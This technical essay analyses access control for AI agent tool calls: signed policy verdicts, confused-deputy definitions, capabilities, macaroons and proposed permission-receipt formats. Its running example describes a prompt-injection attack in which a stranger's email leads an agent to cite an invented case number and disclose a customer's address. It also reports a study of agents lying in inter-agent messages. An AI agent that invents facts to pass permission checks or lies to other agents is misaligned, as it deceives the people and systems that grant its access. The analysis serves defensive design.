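Lampson and colleagues leave time out of the formal logic and treat it informally, giving each premise a lifetime. A conclusion lasts only as long as its shortest-lived premise, so the expiry time t of a signed verdict should depend on how quickly the facts can change. A permission that depends on an open case is out of date once someone closes the case, even if the receipt has an hour left before it expires.

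### Making each premise carry its speaker

*Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) turned this kind of logic into a working design. The requester must construct a proof that it is entitled to access, and the server only checks the proof. The logic is so expressive that no program can find a proof for every true statement, but checking a finished proof is simple.

In their example, Alice wants to read a file called foo on Bob's server. Bob has never seen Alice's key, but he trusts Charlie to say which key belongs to whom. The proof has five premises:

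```
Bob's own assumptions    Charlie is a trusted authority on keys
                         Kc is Charlie's key
                         Alice controls "read foo"
Sent by Alice            Ka signed "read foo"
                         Kc signed "Ka is Alice's key"
```

Bob's server first checks the two signatures. The statement that Ka is Alice's key is signed with Kc, which is Charlie's key, and Bob trusts Charlie on keys, so the server accepts it. The request signed with Ka therefore comes from Alice. Alice controls "read foo", so the server lets her read the file. Every premise is either an assumption Bob made himself or a statement with a known signer, and Bob has said what he trusts each signer about.

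A customer-service version would add the assumption "the case database controls whether a case is open", and the agent would have to submit a statement, signed by the database, that the case is open. If the agent invented a case number, it could sign the claim only with its own key, and the proof would fail because no assumption makes the agent trustworthy about whether a case is open. Bob can also tell clients which premises they need without much risk, because knowing what a proof requires doesn't help anyone get the signatures.

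Appel and Felten also handle time inside the proof. A signer can give a statement an expiry time, and the server supplies its own clock reading as a premise.

Ghosh's *PCM* applies a similar approach to claims in messages between agents, such as "a person approved this refund". Ordinary authentication doesn't help much, because a lying agent with its own key "signs its own lie". In *PCM*, a separate service records the agent's tool calls in a log that the agent can't write to, and the agent must cite those records to support its claims. The receiver marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim supported only by the agent's own report is never marked as proven, even if the agent labels the report as someone else's.

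Ghosh tested this on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. Plain Agent2Agent, a common protocol for such messages, accepted all 712. *PCM* rejected 626, accepted 76 with a warning that something in them was unproven, and accepted 10 without a warning. Those 10 all cited a real event that had since been undone, such as a test suite that passed before someone changed the code. Ghosh wrote both *PCM* and the test, so other kinds of lies might get through more often. *PCM* also depends on a single service to write the records, and offers no protection if an attacker controls it.

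A premise can come from the right source and still mislead, as a flaw in an early draft of *PCM* shows. Agents name their own calls, so an agent could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and cite the approval in a request for a refund. The approval was genuine but covered only the file read. *PCM* now requires the approval record to be linked to the record of the approved call, and the receiver can check that this call matches the current request.

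### If the PDP vets its inputs

One objection is that a well-built PDP checks the facts callers supply before it signs, so its signature on an "allow" is evidence that they are true.

A signed "allow" can be strong evidence that the caller's premise is true if the policy decision point (PDP) looks up the facts itself. Suppose it signs an "allow" in 99% of cases where the premise is true and 0.1% of cases where it is false. The likelihood ratio is 990, so an "allow" raises the odds that the premise is true from 1 to 99 to 10 to 1, or about 91%. All of that increase comes from the lookup. A server that received an unsigned "allow" from the same PDP over a secure connection would have just as much reason to believe the premise. The signature only extends that assurance to servers with no connection to the PDP and to later auditors.

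In Yi's compiler design, the person who issues a fact about a library normally vouches for it by hand. For one restricted kind of program, a checker instead examines every instruction of the function before anyone issues the fact. Authentication is much the same in both cases, but only the checker adds evidence that the fact is true.

The relying party must also know that the PDP vetted this particular fact, and it can't tell that from the verdict. Given a genuine case, a PDP that queries the database and one that accepts any well-formed number both return "allow". Wang and colleagues make it a rule of their architecture that nobody may infer the source of the facts behind an evaluation from the decision alone. They add that a hash or other commitment doesn't show that its contents are true unless someone checked those contents against independent, trusted inputs.

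The policy version in the signed message can sometimes help the relying party work out where a fact came from. If the relying party has a copy of policy p, and the policy's rule calls the case database, an honest PDP running p must have made that call. But many policies just read a field with a name like `case_open`, and the same rule works whether the database or the agent filled it in. To find out which one did, the relying party needs the PDP's configuration or a signed record of the field's source.

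## Whether this is a confused deputy, and the capability answer

A PDP that accepts an agent's claims about a case without checking them is using a signing key the agent lacks, at the agent's request. This closely resembles the compiler in Hardy's example of a confused deputy. Whether it is the same problem matters because capabilities are the well-known remedy for confused deputies. A company that got the diagnosis wrong could adopt capabilities and still disclose the customer's address.

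### Two formal definitions

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a definition short enough to test directly. A privilege is a pair (o, r), meaning an operation and the resource it acts on. A confused deputy exists when a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) meet four conditions:

```
1.  U does not have (o, r)
2.  D has (o, r)
3.  U sends D a request
4.  as a consequence of the request, D carries out (o, r)
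```

In Hardy's story the customer is U, the compiler is D and the privilege is writing to BILL.

These conditions also cover a lot of harmless activity. For example, a payment gateway moves money at its customers' request, using bank access they don't have. Gallo therefore adds the idea of "authority to cause": someone may be entitled to bring about an action without being able to perform it. In the refined definition, a deputy is confused only if the request named the target and the requester wasn't entitled to cause the action. The gateway isn't confused, because its customers are entitled to cause the payments. Nor is the compiler when it writes its statistics, because it does that on its own behalf.

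*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem for AI agents using a graph of permissions, with an arrow from each party to everything it may access. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent has an arrow to the target but the authenticated user who started the task does not. In the paper's example, a user with no access to the personnel database asks to see all employee salaries. The agent can query that database for administrative work, so it shows the user the salaries.

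### The PDP as the deputy

The PDP's privilege is signing an "allow" for cust-12345. The agent can't sign one, but its call leads to the request that prompts the PDP to sign. Gallo's basic definition therefore fits the call with invented facts, but it fits the honest call just as well, because the agent lacks the signing key in both cases.

The refined definition handles this case better. Alice's agent was entitled to cause a signed "allow" while she had an open case for the customer, but not when it cited case-99999. Applying the definition requires knowing whether an open case exists, which the PDP never checked. It also requires deciding which rule sets the entitlement. The company meant "an open case for that customer", but its policy file accepts any case number in the right format. Under the policy file, the agent was entitled to its "allow", so there was no confusion. The company's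 intention seems the better standard, because judging a policy only by its own rules can't show that those rules are wrong. Gallo's model takes the requester's authority as given, so it doesn't settle which standard to use.

A bigger difference from Hardy's compiler is that the compiler had two authorities and used the wrong one, whereas the PDP has one key and uses it for the job the company gave it. Tymshare's first repair, which let a program specify which authority it was using, would not help here because the PDP has no other authority to specify.

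Siu and colleagues' definition fits the PDP badly because a stateless PDP has no access to the target, the customer records. One could treat the signed "allow" itself as the target, but their examples all involve access to data and tools.

### The tool server as the deputy

The tool server looks more like the compiler, because it uses its own access to customer records to read the record the caller names. Without an open case, neither Alice nor her agent is entitled to have the server read that record. Under Gallo's refined definition, this is a confused deputy, again provided that the company's intention determines what they are entitled to do.

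The likeness is still imperfect. Hardy's compiler never checked whether the customer was allowed to write to BILL. The tool server did require a decision about this caller and this record, and it checked the signed answer in five ways, so its mistake came more from false information than from confusion about authority.

Siu and colleagues treat the agent as the deputy, so applying their definition here means putting the tool server in the agent's place. The definition also requires that an authenticated user started the task. In the attack, Alice asked only for draft replies, and the instruction to look up the customer came from a stranger's email. Under their framework, this is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the lookup didn't serve Alice's objective. The definition fits much better when there is no attacker. Suppose Alice asks for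 the customer's address, and her agent mistakenly reuses the number of the closed case from her old notes. Alice is authenticated, she no longer has permission but the tool server does, and her request leads to the lookup.

The framework can also describe the false premise itself, using a function that maps every input to its source. Siu and colleagues illustrate this with a cooking assistant that reads a recipe website containing hidden instructions about which payment card to use. They call this a violation even though the user wanted to buy the ingredients, but their combined formula allows it. The formula accepts instructions from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the user's objective, and elsewhere it already requires every action to serve that objective, so the source condition never blocks anything by itself. It would also allow a false case number in a lookup that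 Alice had requested.

The agent is also a deputy if the email's writer counts as the user. Gallo notes that Hardy's file name reappears in agent systems as a parameter somebody else can influence, such as a document number. The clearest example is when Alice does have an open case for cust-12345 and the hostile email cites it correctly. The agent then uses its right to read the record at the request of the email's writer, who has no such right. If the case is invented, the agent has no right to misuse, only a way to get one.

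### Untrusted inputs: a plainer description

Two entries in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses could apply. One of them, *CWE-441*, covers the confused deputy. It describes a product that passes on a request without preserving who made it, so that the product itself appears to be the source. In MITRE's example, untrusted code on a chip may not read certain protected registers. The code instead tells the direct memory access (DMA) controller, which moves data around the chip, to copy their contents to memory that the code can read. The controller makes the request under its own identity and succeeds. The fix is for the controller to forward the identity of the code that started the request, so that the chip can refuse it.

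In the `get_customer` call, that fix is already in place. The gateway correctly forwards Alice's identity and the agent's, but it drops the information about who vouched for the case number. The entry's text is about the origin of the request, though one could stretch it to cover the origin of each fact. The "confused deputy" label is also too broad to help much in choosing a repair. MITRE says it could arguably describe most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker, since the attacked program nearly always has some access the attacker wants.

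MITRE's *CWE-807*, "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision", applies directly to the worked example. It covers a protection mechanism that relies on an input an untrusted party can change to bypass it. In one of its examples, a website reads the user's role from a cookie, a small piece of data stored in the user's browser, so the user can edit the cookie and become an administrator. In the worked example, the mechanism is the PDP's rule and the input is the case number.

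The remedies in this entry are also more useful, though one of them doesn't help with case-99999. If the client has to store security data, MITRE recommends a message authentication code, a keyed checksum that reveals any change. This works for a role that the server wrote into the cookie and must get back unaltered. But no server ever issued the number case-99999, so there is no correct original to compare it with. MITRE also advises designers to look for ways to avoid relying on submitted inputs altogether, as a PDP does when it searches the case database for itself.

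People who register real flaws seem to make the same distinction between lying to a check and borrowing an authority. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* pages, part of a public vulnerability database, list 222 flaws under CWE-807, including one in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Before version 2026.3.22, OpenClaw's permission check trusted hints about a tool's identity that an attacker could supply, which let a dangerous tool run without the usual prompt. GCVE instead lists CWE-441 for 9router, a program that relays requests to AI companies. An outsider could get 9router to use its owner's credentials.

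Both descriptions can fit one incident. For the invented case number, CWE-807 describes the cause, and "confused deputy" describes one of the results, because the tool server used its access for someone who shouldn't have benefited from it.

### Karp and Chadwick

In September 2022, participants on a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list argued for a week about whether a PEP and a PDP can produce a confused deputy. The list covered verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about their holder, such as a role or a qualification. David Chadwick defended the PEP/PDP design against Alan Karp, who favored capabilities. Karp (2022) argued in *Funded Deployments of Verifiable Credentials* that the problem starts when a user names an object and the service must use its own permissions on it.

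Chadwick first replied that this describes a stupid deputy, and that an intelligent one uses only the user's privileges, whatever form they come in, so capabilities are irrelevant. Karp answered that if the user passes only a name, which carries no permission, even an intelligent deputy has only its own permissions to use. A deputy that receives a capability can still use the wrong permission, but it can avoid doing so.

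Chadwick then made a stronger claim, that the design had no deputy to confuse. In his account, the PEP belongs to whoever runs the resource. It tells the user which credentials a request needs, passes those to the PDP, and never adds its own. It can't reuse the user's credentials elsewhere because it can't prove that they are its own. Before the service uses its own access to the database, the PDP has established that the user is entitled to the result. A wrong policy may let in someone who shouldn't have access, but Chadwick called that a bug, not a confused deputy. He later refined the claim to say there was no *separate* deputy, since the PEP itself acts on the user's behalf.

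Karp agreed that the PEP can't be confused, because it has no permission to use the resources it guards. In his account, the deputy was a service between the user and the PEP. When someone asks a translation service to read one file and write another, the service does the reading and writing, so the PEP evaluates the service's request. Karp thought such intermediaries were normal and that a request might pass through dozens of them before reaching the resource.

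His best example adapts Hardy's. A service reads an input file and writes an output file, both chosen by the user, and also updates its own billing file. The user supplies a credential for the chosen files, and the service supplies one for the billing file. This is safe if the service sends the PDP a separate request for each file, but engineers often combine requests for speed or reliability. The PDP then receives two credentials and several file names and, as Karp pointed out, has no way to match credentials to files. If the user names the billing file as the output, the service's credential covers it, and the PDP may allow the write.

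Chadwick called the combining an implementation bug. He concluded that either design is safe if the implementation is sound and unsafe if it isn't. Karp conceded this but added that "you have to work really hard to create a confused deputy with capabilities."

Part of the dispute was about terminology. Sporny (2022), another participant, complained that Chadwick was redefining terms that already had formal meanings. Karp has the stronger argument on the design question, because engineers routinely combine requests and doing so shouldn't make access control less secure. But Chadwick's account is closer to what happened with the invented case number: the PDP evaluated the right user, used no privileges of its own to reach the data, and applied a bad rule. Requiring each argument to come with its own proof would catch both Karp's problem, where the PDP has more credentials than it can match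 to the arguments, and the customer-service problem, where an argument has no credential. In the customer-service case, the agent would have no proof to attach to case-99999.

Two smaller exchanges bear on whether the PDP itself can be the deputy. Chadwick asked about a deputy that can both fill in and sign checks, when the person giving the order can do only one of those. Karp accepted this as a potential confused deputy, and a PDP that signs what an agent has filled in is similar. Dave Longley proposed that the confusion arises when a verifier doesn't know what a credential was for and accepts whatever the presenter claims. Karp called that backward, at least for Hardy's compiler. Karp was right about the compiler, but Longley's version fairly describes the PDP.

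### Passing the right with the name

Hardy's capability combines an object's name with the right to use it, in a form that nobody can forge. An open file is an example. A program that has opened a file for writing can pass the open file to another program, which can then write to the file without needing its own permission.

With capabilities, Hardy's customer would open the output file under the customer's own permissions and give the compiler the open file. The compiler would have a separate capability for its statistics. To send the output to BILL, the customer would first have to open BILL for writing, and the operating system would refuse. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft that Karp edits, retell the story with a call that translates `a.c`. The call runs with Bob's permissions, and Alice may only read `log.txt`:

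```
with names           compile("a.c", "log.txt")
with capabilities    compile(read a.c, write a.out)
```

Alice can write any name she likes in the upper call. In the lower call she can pass only rights she has, and she has no right to write to `log.txt`. The compiler doesn't need to inspect her choice or decide whose authority to use, because she passes the authority along with the file.

For the customer record, suppose the case system issues a capability when it assigns case-67890 to Alice:

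```
operation    read
resource     customer cust-12345
valid        while case-67890 is open
```

Alice's agent presents this capability to `get_customer` instead of a customer number and a case number, and the tool returns the record it refers to. An email can contain the text "case-99999", but the agent can't turn text into a capability. The PDP no longer has a claim about a case to accept or reject, because the system that manages cases made the decision when it issued the capability.

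The capability's scope matters a good deal. If Alice's agent had a capability covering every customer, it would have to name the record separately, and a hostile email could influence that name. Bucci and colleagues identify this separation of the resource's name from the permission as the cause of the vulnerability. They advise the holder of a broad permission to first derive a permission for the single resource it wants and then use that. Karp makes a similar point about OAuth 2, a common standard for access tokens. In an OAuth request, the web address names the resource and a header carries the permission. Together they amount to a capability as long as nobody separates them.

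By this standard, the signed verdict in the worked example was already a capability, or very nearly one. It applied to one tool and one exact set of arguments, the server accepted it as sufficient, and the agent couldn't have forged it. It combined the object's name with the right to access it, as Hardy recommended. The stranger still got the address because the PDP had issued the verdict based on facts supplied by the agent.

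Capabilities remove the need to choose among authorities, which was the compiler's problem, but they don't determine who should get one. In the 2022 thread, Karp said that roles, attributes and access lists are good ways to decide who gets which capabilities. Chadwick replied that a bug in that policy would give a capability to someone who shouldn't have it, and Karp agreed. If the case system issued its capability to any agent that claimed to be working on a case, the company would have the same problem one step earlier, because an agent could get the capability by making a false claim.

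A capability also can't stop an agent from misusing a right it properly has, for instance by mailing the address to a stranger while Alice's case is open. Withholding the right to send mail outside the company would prevent this, but a support agent needs that right to answer customers.

### Macaroons and task warrants

Macaroons are a practical form of token that can be narrowed but not widened. The server starts with a secret root key and computes a chain of keyed hashes (HMACs), each of which uses the previous result as its key:

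```
s0 = HMAC(root key, identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "customer = cust-12345")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")
```

The holder receives the identifier, the conditions and s2. The holder can use s2 as a key to add another condition, such as an expiry time, before passing the token to an agent. The holder can't remove the condition "operation = read", because that requires s1, which the holder doesn't have. The server recomputes the chain from the root key and tests each condition.

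Gallo observes that a macaroon is still a bearer credential, so whoever has it can use it, even for an unrelated task, unless a condition ties it to a particular request. A condition can also require a separate token from another service, such as one from the case database confirming that case-67890 is open. This checks the fact with the authoritative source at the time of use, which the chain of hashes can't do alone.

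A signed task warrant states what an agent may do for one task, and Alice, or a system acting for her, signs it before the agent starts. The credential that Karp recommended in 2022 is close to this. It names a single resource and the operations permitted on it, and the user issues a new one to each deputy so that the user can limit, revoke and audit each credential separately. An ordinary verifiable credential, which describes its holder, is a poor substitute. Karp objected in 2025 to designs that used such credentials for AI agents' permissions. In *Signs of adoption of CCG specifications*, Sporny (2025) agreed that this was a mistake, noted that the credential standard itself describes authorization as an inappropriate use, and recommended a draft specification for capabilities instead.

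The timing of a warrant gives it much of its value. If Alice signs it before her agent opens the morning's mail, nothing in the mail can change it. Gallo's model makes this precise for a chain of steps. Let C₀ be the set of privileges selected for the original request and Cᵢ the set available at step i. Each step must be a genuine continuation of the one before and may keep or drop privileges but not add any:

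```
Cₙ ⊆ ... ⊆ C₁ ⊆ C₀
```

If C₀ contains only "read the inbox" and "draft replies", no later step can validly look up cust-12345, whatever case number the agent cites. If C₀ includes customer lookups because Alice's job requires them, the model permits the call and cannot take into account facts such as whether a case is open.

The guarantee also depends on attributing each action to the request that caused it. Gallo (2026) acknowledges in *Beyond Proof of Possession* that a manipulated agent might present an action as self-initiated and start a new chain with the agent's own privileges. To prevent this, Gallo says, every action must pass through a checkpoint, and the system must correctly determine what caused it. The second requirement is hard to meet with a language model, because it reads Alice's instruction and the stranger's email as one stream of text.

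## What standards and receipt formats say about where inputs come from

Specifications are good evidence of what their designers assume. If they assume that someone else has verified the facts a permission check uses, an engineer can follow the specification exactly and still disclose the customer's address.

### Why a PDP trusts the component that asks

Authorization API 1.0, by Gazitt and colleagues, briefly addresses how a policy decision point (PDP) can know that the policy enforcement point (PEP) is sending correct values. It raises the question for attribute-based access control (ABAC), which decides access from facts about the user, the resource and the circumstances. It says the PDP must trust the PEP, since the PEP is "ultimately responsible for enforcing the decision".

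That is a good reason when the PEP guards the resource. A gateway in front of the customer records could let a call through without querying the PDP, or query it and ignore a "deny". Sending the PDP false facts wouldn't let the gateway do anything it couldn't already do, so designing the PDP to distrust the gateway would add overhead and no protection. The gateway can still send wrong facts by mistake, for instance if its copy of the staff directory is out of date, but the company runs the gateway and can fix it.

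The reasoning assumes that the PEP is the source of the values and that the verdict affects only what that PEP guards. Tool calls by AI agents can break both assumptions.

In the `get_customer` call, the gateway only forwards a case number that the agent invented. Unlike the gateway, the agent can't reach the records by itself, so a false value could get it access it doesn't have. In Lampson and colleagues' notation, "gateway says (agent says c)" becomes "gateway says c", and the PDP's trust in the gateway now extends to the agent.

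The agent may also query the PDP directly. By convention, Gazitt and colleagues call every client of their API a PEP, even one that enforces nothing. The trust clause therefore covers an agent that sends its own queries, although the reason for the clause doesn't apply there. They advise the PDP to authenticate its clients, but mainly to prevent flooding and stop outsiders from working out the policy by trial and error. Authentication would identify the agent but wouldn't confirm that the case exists.

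An unsigned answer to the agent does little harm if the tool server still runs its own check. A signed answer is riskier because the server might accept the agent's copy in place of that check, and then one false string is enough to get the record.

A third party, such as an auditor or another company's server, may rely on a signed "allow" without knowing which PEP sent the inputs or whether that PEP guarded anything. Gazitt and colleagues wrote their signing clause mainly for the PEP, which can use the signature to detect changes made by a proxy. They add that verification "ensures response accuracy and completeness", but accuracy here can only mean that the PEP received what the PDP sent.

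The shortest valid response is a single true or false, which doesn't identify the request either. A PDP may add an explanation but doesn't have to. In one of the standard's examples, it returns the network address, time and operating system that led it to deny a request. A third party who received only the signed true or false would have to trust someone else about what the request was, as well as about the facts.

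Gazitt and colleagues take the terms PDP and PEP and their definitions from two older documents. One is XACML, a language for writing access policies from the standards body OASIS. The other is Special Publication 800-162, a guide to ABAC from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They cite no source for the trust rule, which they present as an assumption of the model. That assumption was presumably reasonable when the PEP was ordinary business software, because a web server that looks up a user's department in the staff directory would normally pass on the value it found. With an AI agent, the values in the same structure come from a program that a stranger's email can redirect.

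### What the tool-call draft checks

Tulshibagwale and Olivier's February 2026 draft for MCP puts tool calls into this structure, and its security section is mostly about integrity. Its strictest requirement is that the PEP validate the access token before using anything in it. The draft also requires an encrypted connection between the PEP and the PDP.

Their other checks are recommendations. A gateway or client that acts as the PEP should confirm that the mapping from arguments to request fields is well formed and refers only to arguments in the tool's definition. Companies should also confirm that at least one PEP on the path of each call reads the mapping. Otherwise no PDP check takes place, and access depends on whatever other controls exist, such as the token's general permissions.

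The invented case number passes all of these checks because the token is Alice's, the mapping is well formed, and the tool's definition lists an argument named `case`. The security section does not address whether an argument's value is true.

Tulshibagwale and Olivier elsewhere describe arguments as "caller-supplied values", so they were clearly aware of where arguments come from. They also want policies to trust the user and the agent to different degrees, so they put the user in the subject and the agent's identity in the context. This separates the two identities but doesn't separate the facts each party asserts. The context can hold the agent's verified identity alongside its unverified claims.

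The gateway actually has the missing information. Each field in the mapping has a short expression that shows its origin:

```
agent    token.client_id
case     params.arguments.case
```

In an expression, anything that starts with `token` comes from the login service, and anything that starts with `params` comes from the agent's call. A gateway could read the origin from the expression and send it to the PDP as a label. This would also work for derived values. In the `transfer_funds` example, the expression that sets sensitivity to "high" or "standard" uses `params.arguments.amount`, so the label would show that the agent's argument had determined the sensitivity. In the draft, however, the gateway sends the PDP only the resulting values. A later OpenID rule does limit how such values can be used, since it prohibits granting privilege on the basis of values that a caller merely declares.

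### Five ways to record a permission

Of the formats that several people have proposed for recording that an agent had permission to act, five differ enough to be worth comparing. Four are single-author Internet-Drafts, which are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and expire after six months unless someone updates them. The fifth is a draft ERC, a proposed convention for applications on the Ethereum blockchain.

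- **Acta receipts.** This is the format from the worked example, in which the PDP or a gateway signs each decision. The current version of Farley's draft dates from August 2026 and expires on 2 March 2027.
- **EMILIA receipts.** In the format that Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes, a human approver signs one exact action before it happens. This draft also dates from August and expires on 10 February 2027.
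- **The Delegation Receipt Protocol.** Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, has the user sign the limits of a task before the agent starts. The June draft expires on 15 December 2026. Nelson, in *Individual Submission*, a message to an IETF mailing list, presented the protocol as a personal proposal.
- **ERC-8354 verdicts.** Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad (2026), in *ERC-8354*, replace the signature with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing all of its inputs. They created the draft in July 2026.
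- **AuthZEN token issuance.** Gazitt's draft covers the moment when a login service asks a PDP whether to issue an access token. It dates from August and expires on 6 February 2027.

| Format | Who signs | What the signature or proof covers | Who supplies the inputs | Place for an input's source | Limits the authors admit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acta | PDP or gateway | Tool, decision and time; hashes of the policy and arguments are optional | Whoever the signer gets them from | Optional list of evidence | An "allow" doesn't show that the tool ran |
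| EMILIA | Human approver | One action, the policy version, the intended recipient and an expiry time | The agent proposes the action; approval software builds the rest | Optional fields for the agent's reason and identity, treated as claims | No proof that the approver understood the action or that it took place |
| Delegation Receipt Protocol | User | Allowed and forbidden actions, time window, hash of the operator's instructions | The user sets limits; the agent's side describes each action | Optional label for the source of an instruction | The limits may not match what the user meant |
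| ERC-8354 | Nobody; the policy's operator supplies a proof | Agent, policy version, action, permitted executor and expiry time | The enforcing program recomputes the action; the operator supplies the rules | A tag for how the verdict came about, but none for single inputs | A valid verdict doesn't show that the policy is correct or fair |
| Token issuance | Login service, on the token it issues | The token; the draft defines no signed verdict | Login service, after its own checks; the client can name the target and permissions it wants | None | A PDP may ignore everything in the context |

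The signature in an Acta receipt may cover less than it does in the worked example, because Farley makes the hashes of the arguments and the policy optional. A conforming receipt needs only its type, the tool's name, the decision, the time and the signer's identifier. A `get_customer` receipt with only those fields would fit a request for any customer's record.

Farley also recommends a field for matching two systems' receipts about the same action. The field is a hash of the agent's identifier, the action type, the required permissions and the time, but not the tool's arguments. Two PDPs' receipts could therefore have the same hash even if the PDPs evaluated requests for different customers, or if both accepted the same invented case.

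### Who gets to state the facts

The trust clause in the general standard fits Gazitt's token draft well. The login service authenticates the client, checks the grant that entitles the client to request a token, and identifies the subject before it asks the PDP. It also issues the token, so it enforces the decision itself. The client can choose which service the token is for and which permissions to request, but any token it receives will contain those same values. The draft also requires the login service to reject any PDP response that would allow more access than the login service would otherwise have granted.

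Fatonie and colleagues require strict action binding, in which the program that enforces a verdict, called a guard, must compute a fingerprint of the action it is about to execute and compare it with the fingerprint in the verdict. The guard may not accept a fingerprint from the caller. Their proof also shows that the committed rules return "allow" for this action, which a signature alone does not show.

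But the proof can't show that outside facts are true. Fatonie and colleagues apply the rules to the action and to "the agent context", but the public part of the verdict doesn't identify what that context contains, apart from the agent's identifier. If a rule depended on whether a support case was open, someone would have to supply that fact to the proving program, and the proof would be just as valid if it were false. Fatonie and colleagues describe a verdict as "an integrity property only", although they are warning about bad policies there, not bad inputs.

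An ERC-8354 verdict distinguishes four outcomes: the policy allowed the action, a rule refused it, nothing authorized it, or the policy could not be evaluated. This distinction would help any PDP that looks up facts. If the PDP can't reach the case database, it can return the fourth outcome, so an auditor can tell the failure from a refusal.

Schrock has the clearest rule about agents' claims: "The initiator must gain nothing by saying the right words". An agent that sends an action to a human for approval may attach a reason, chosen from six categories such as "irreversibility" or "uncertainty", and a statement of up to 280 characters. The approver's signature covers both, but only as the agent's claims. The approval screen must show the statement as an unverified claim, separate from the description of the action. Policy software must not use the reason to skip an approver, relax a threshold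 or raise a trust score.

That rule would have stopped the attack in the worked example if it had applied to the case number, but it protects only the optional field that holds the agent's reason. If the action itself included a case number, the approver would see the number and could sign without looking it up. Schrock states that a valid approval is not "proof of current external facts". A human approver may well check those facts, but the signature shows only that they approved the action. Schrock also warns that people who face many requests start to approve without reading, and suggests watching for signatures that arrive too quickly and for approvers who never refuse.

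Schrock also places little trust in the party that presents the approval. The relying party must decide for itself who should have approved the action and which recipient the approval must name. Otherwise an attacker could collect valid signatures from the wrong people. The approver's screen must also build its description from the exact data the approver will sign, never from a separate summary, because a summary of a payment could name a familiar supplier while the signed data named the attacker's account.

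In Nelson's protocol, the agent's side supplies much more. The agent must run all fifteen of the protocol's checks itself before each action. Check 13, which Nelson calls the primary defence against prompt injection, compares the source of the instruction behind an action with the user's list of trusted sources. The verification procedure runs this check only if the action includes a source field. A manipulated agent that could fill in the field might write "user".

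Check 15 has a similar weakness. It tests whether the user's roles have changed since the user signed, but the verifier's caller supplies the current roles. If the caller omits them, the check doesn't run. If the roles have changed, the default setting still permits the action and requests a new authorization. A company can choose to block the action instead, but it would still need to get the roles from the staff directory rather than from the agent.

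The protocol can let an agent influence its own limits. Nelson reasons that users can't predict which permissions a task needs, so the agent first runs in a sandbox with made-up data while software records what it tries to do. The user then reviews and signs a draft list of permissions. This probably produces better limits than guessing, and the draft list denies deletions, payments and program execution by default. But a guided mode observes the agent, approves the list and finalizes it in one step. An agent that looked up customers during its trial run could then receive permission to do so without anyone considering whether it should.

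### Recording the evidence behind a decision

The August 2026 version of Farley's draft most directly addresses the missing source of a fact. Farley credits Seydou Diaby of UseTruth with observing that a receipt records which decision the signer made but not what the decision was based on. The proposal adds an optional list of evidence to the receipt. Each entry gives a kind of fact, such as identity or consent, its source, and its state at the time (satisfied, unverified, stale, failed or not applicable).

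For the genuine call in the worked example, an entry might look like this:

```
dimension    authorization
state        satisfied
source
  authority  case database
  ref        hash of (case-67890, cust-12345, alice@example.com)
  kid        identifier of the case database's key
  sig        signature by the case database
as_of        time of the lookup
```

The database's signature covers the kind of fact, the state, the reference and the time. For case-99999, the database would have no open case to sign for. An honest PDP with no connection to the database could still write "unverified". An auditor could then search for approvals with unverified entries, which isn't possible with the two nearly identical receipts in the worked example.

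Farley warns that the list can easily create false confidence. The PDP or gateway that signs the receipt writes every entry, including the name of the authority, so an entry without an outside signature is only the signer's own claim. A relying party may treat an entry as independent support only if all of these hold:

1. the entry has a signature from the source;
2. the relying party got the source's public key from somewhere other than the receipt, and it matches the identifier in the entry;
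3. the key belongs to a party outside the receipt signer's control;
4. the signature verifies under that key.

Without the third condition, a PDP could confirm its own claims with a second key.

This condition guards against a dishonest PDP, but caller-supplied premises let an agent mislead an honest one, as in the worked example. A signature from the company's own case database would expose the invented case number, even though an outside auditor might not consider the database independent because the company runs both systems. For this attack, the source has to be outside the agent's control, but who else controls it matters less.

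A genuine entry can also be irrelevant to the tool call. The database signs a statement about a case, not a particular tool call, so the same entry can legitimately appear in many receipts. If the reference covered only the case number, an entry for the attacker's own complaint could accompany a request for someone else's record. Farley leaves the relying party to judge whether the reference and the date fit the action.

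The list also doesn't change the verdict by itself. A PDP can sign "allow" beside an entry marked "unverified", and a verifier that doesn't support the list must still verify the receipt's signature but otherwise ignore the entries. A signer may also withhold whole entries, so an auditor may not see the full basis for the decision. The company would still need a rule to refuse the call when the evidence is missing.

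### Conforming software and real behaviour

These documents don't show how a running system fills in its fields. One company may have connected its PDP to the case database, while another may issue Acta receipts that omit every optional field, and both would follow the specifications.

Schrock defines three levels of deployment. At the strongest, the system that performs the action verifies the approval first and refuses to act without it. At the weakest, the action goes ahead regardless, and the receipt is only for later audit. Each receipt is supposed to include its level, but Schrock acknowledges that the reference software doesn't do this yet. The newest part of the format, the approval that a system verifies before acting, has one reference verifier and 27 generated test cases from the same code repository.

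Nelson reports 1,305 passing tests for a prototype that uses software in place of the hardware meant to confirm which model is running. Nelson also acknowledges that a compromised agent program could ask the verifier for permission, receive it, and then ignore the limits. Preventing this, Nelson says, requires enforcement in the hardware and the operating system kernel.

Tests like these check whether software follows its specification. If the specification lets the caller supply the user's current roles, a verifier that accepts false roles is working as designed. To find out which facts a real policy depends on and who supplies them, someone has to read the code and configuration, or attack a running system such as Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport.

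## Code audits and controlled experiments

In 2026, researchers read systems' code to find where their facts came from, and attacked systems to see what happened when some of those facts were false. They had built most of these systems themselves. The results are fairly good evidence of how often agents attempt forbidden actions, but only indirect evidence about signed decisions based on false facts.

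### What agent frameworks check by default

Many programmers connect a model to its tools with a framework, a library that passes the model's tool calls to ordinary functions. LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit all let the programmer choose which tools an agent has. By default, none of them checks before each call whether the agent is allowed to use the argument values in that call. An agent with a payout tool can therefore pay any account unless the programmer adds a check.

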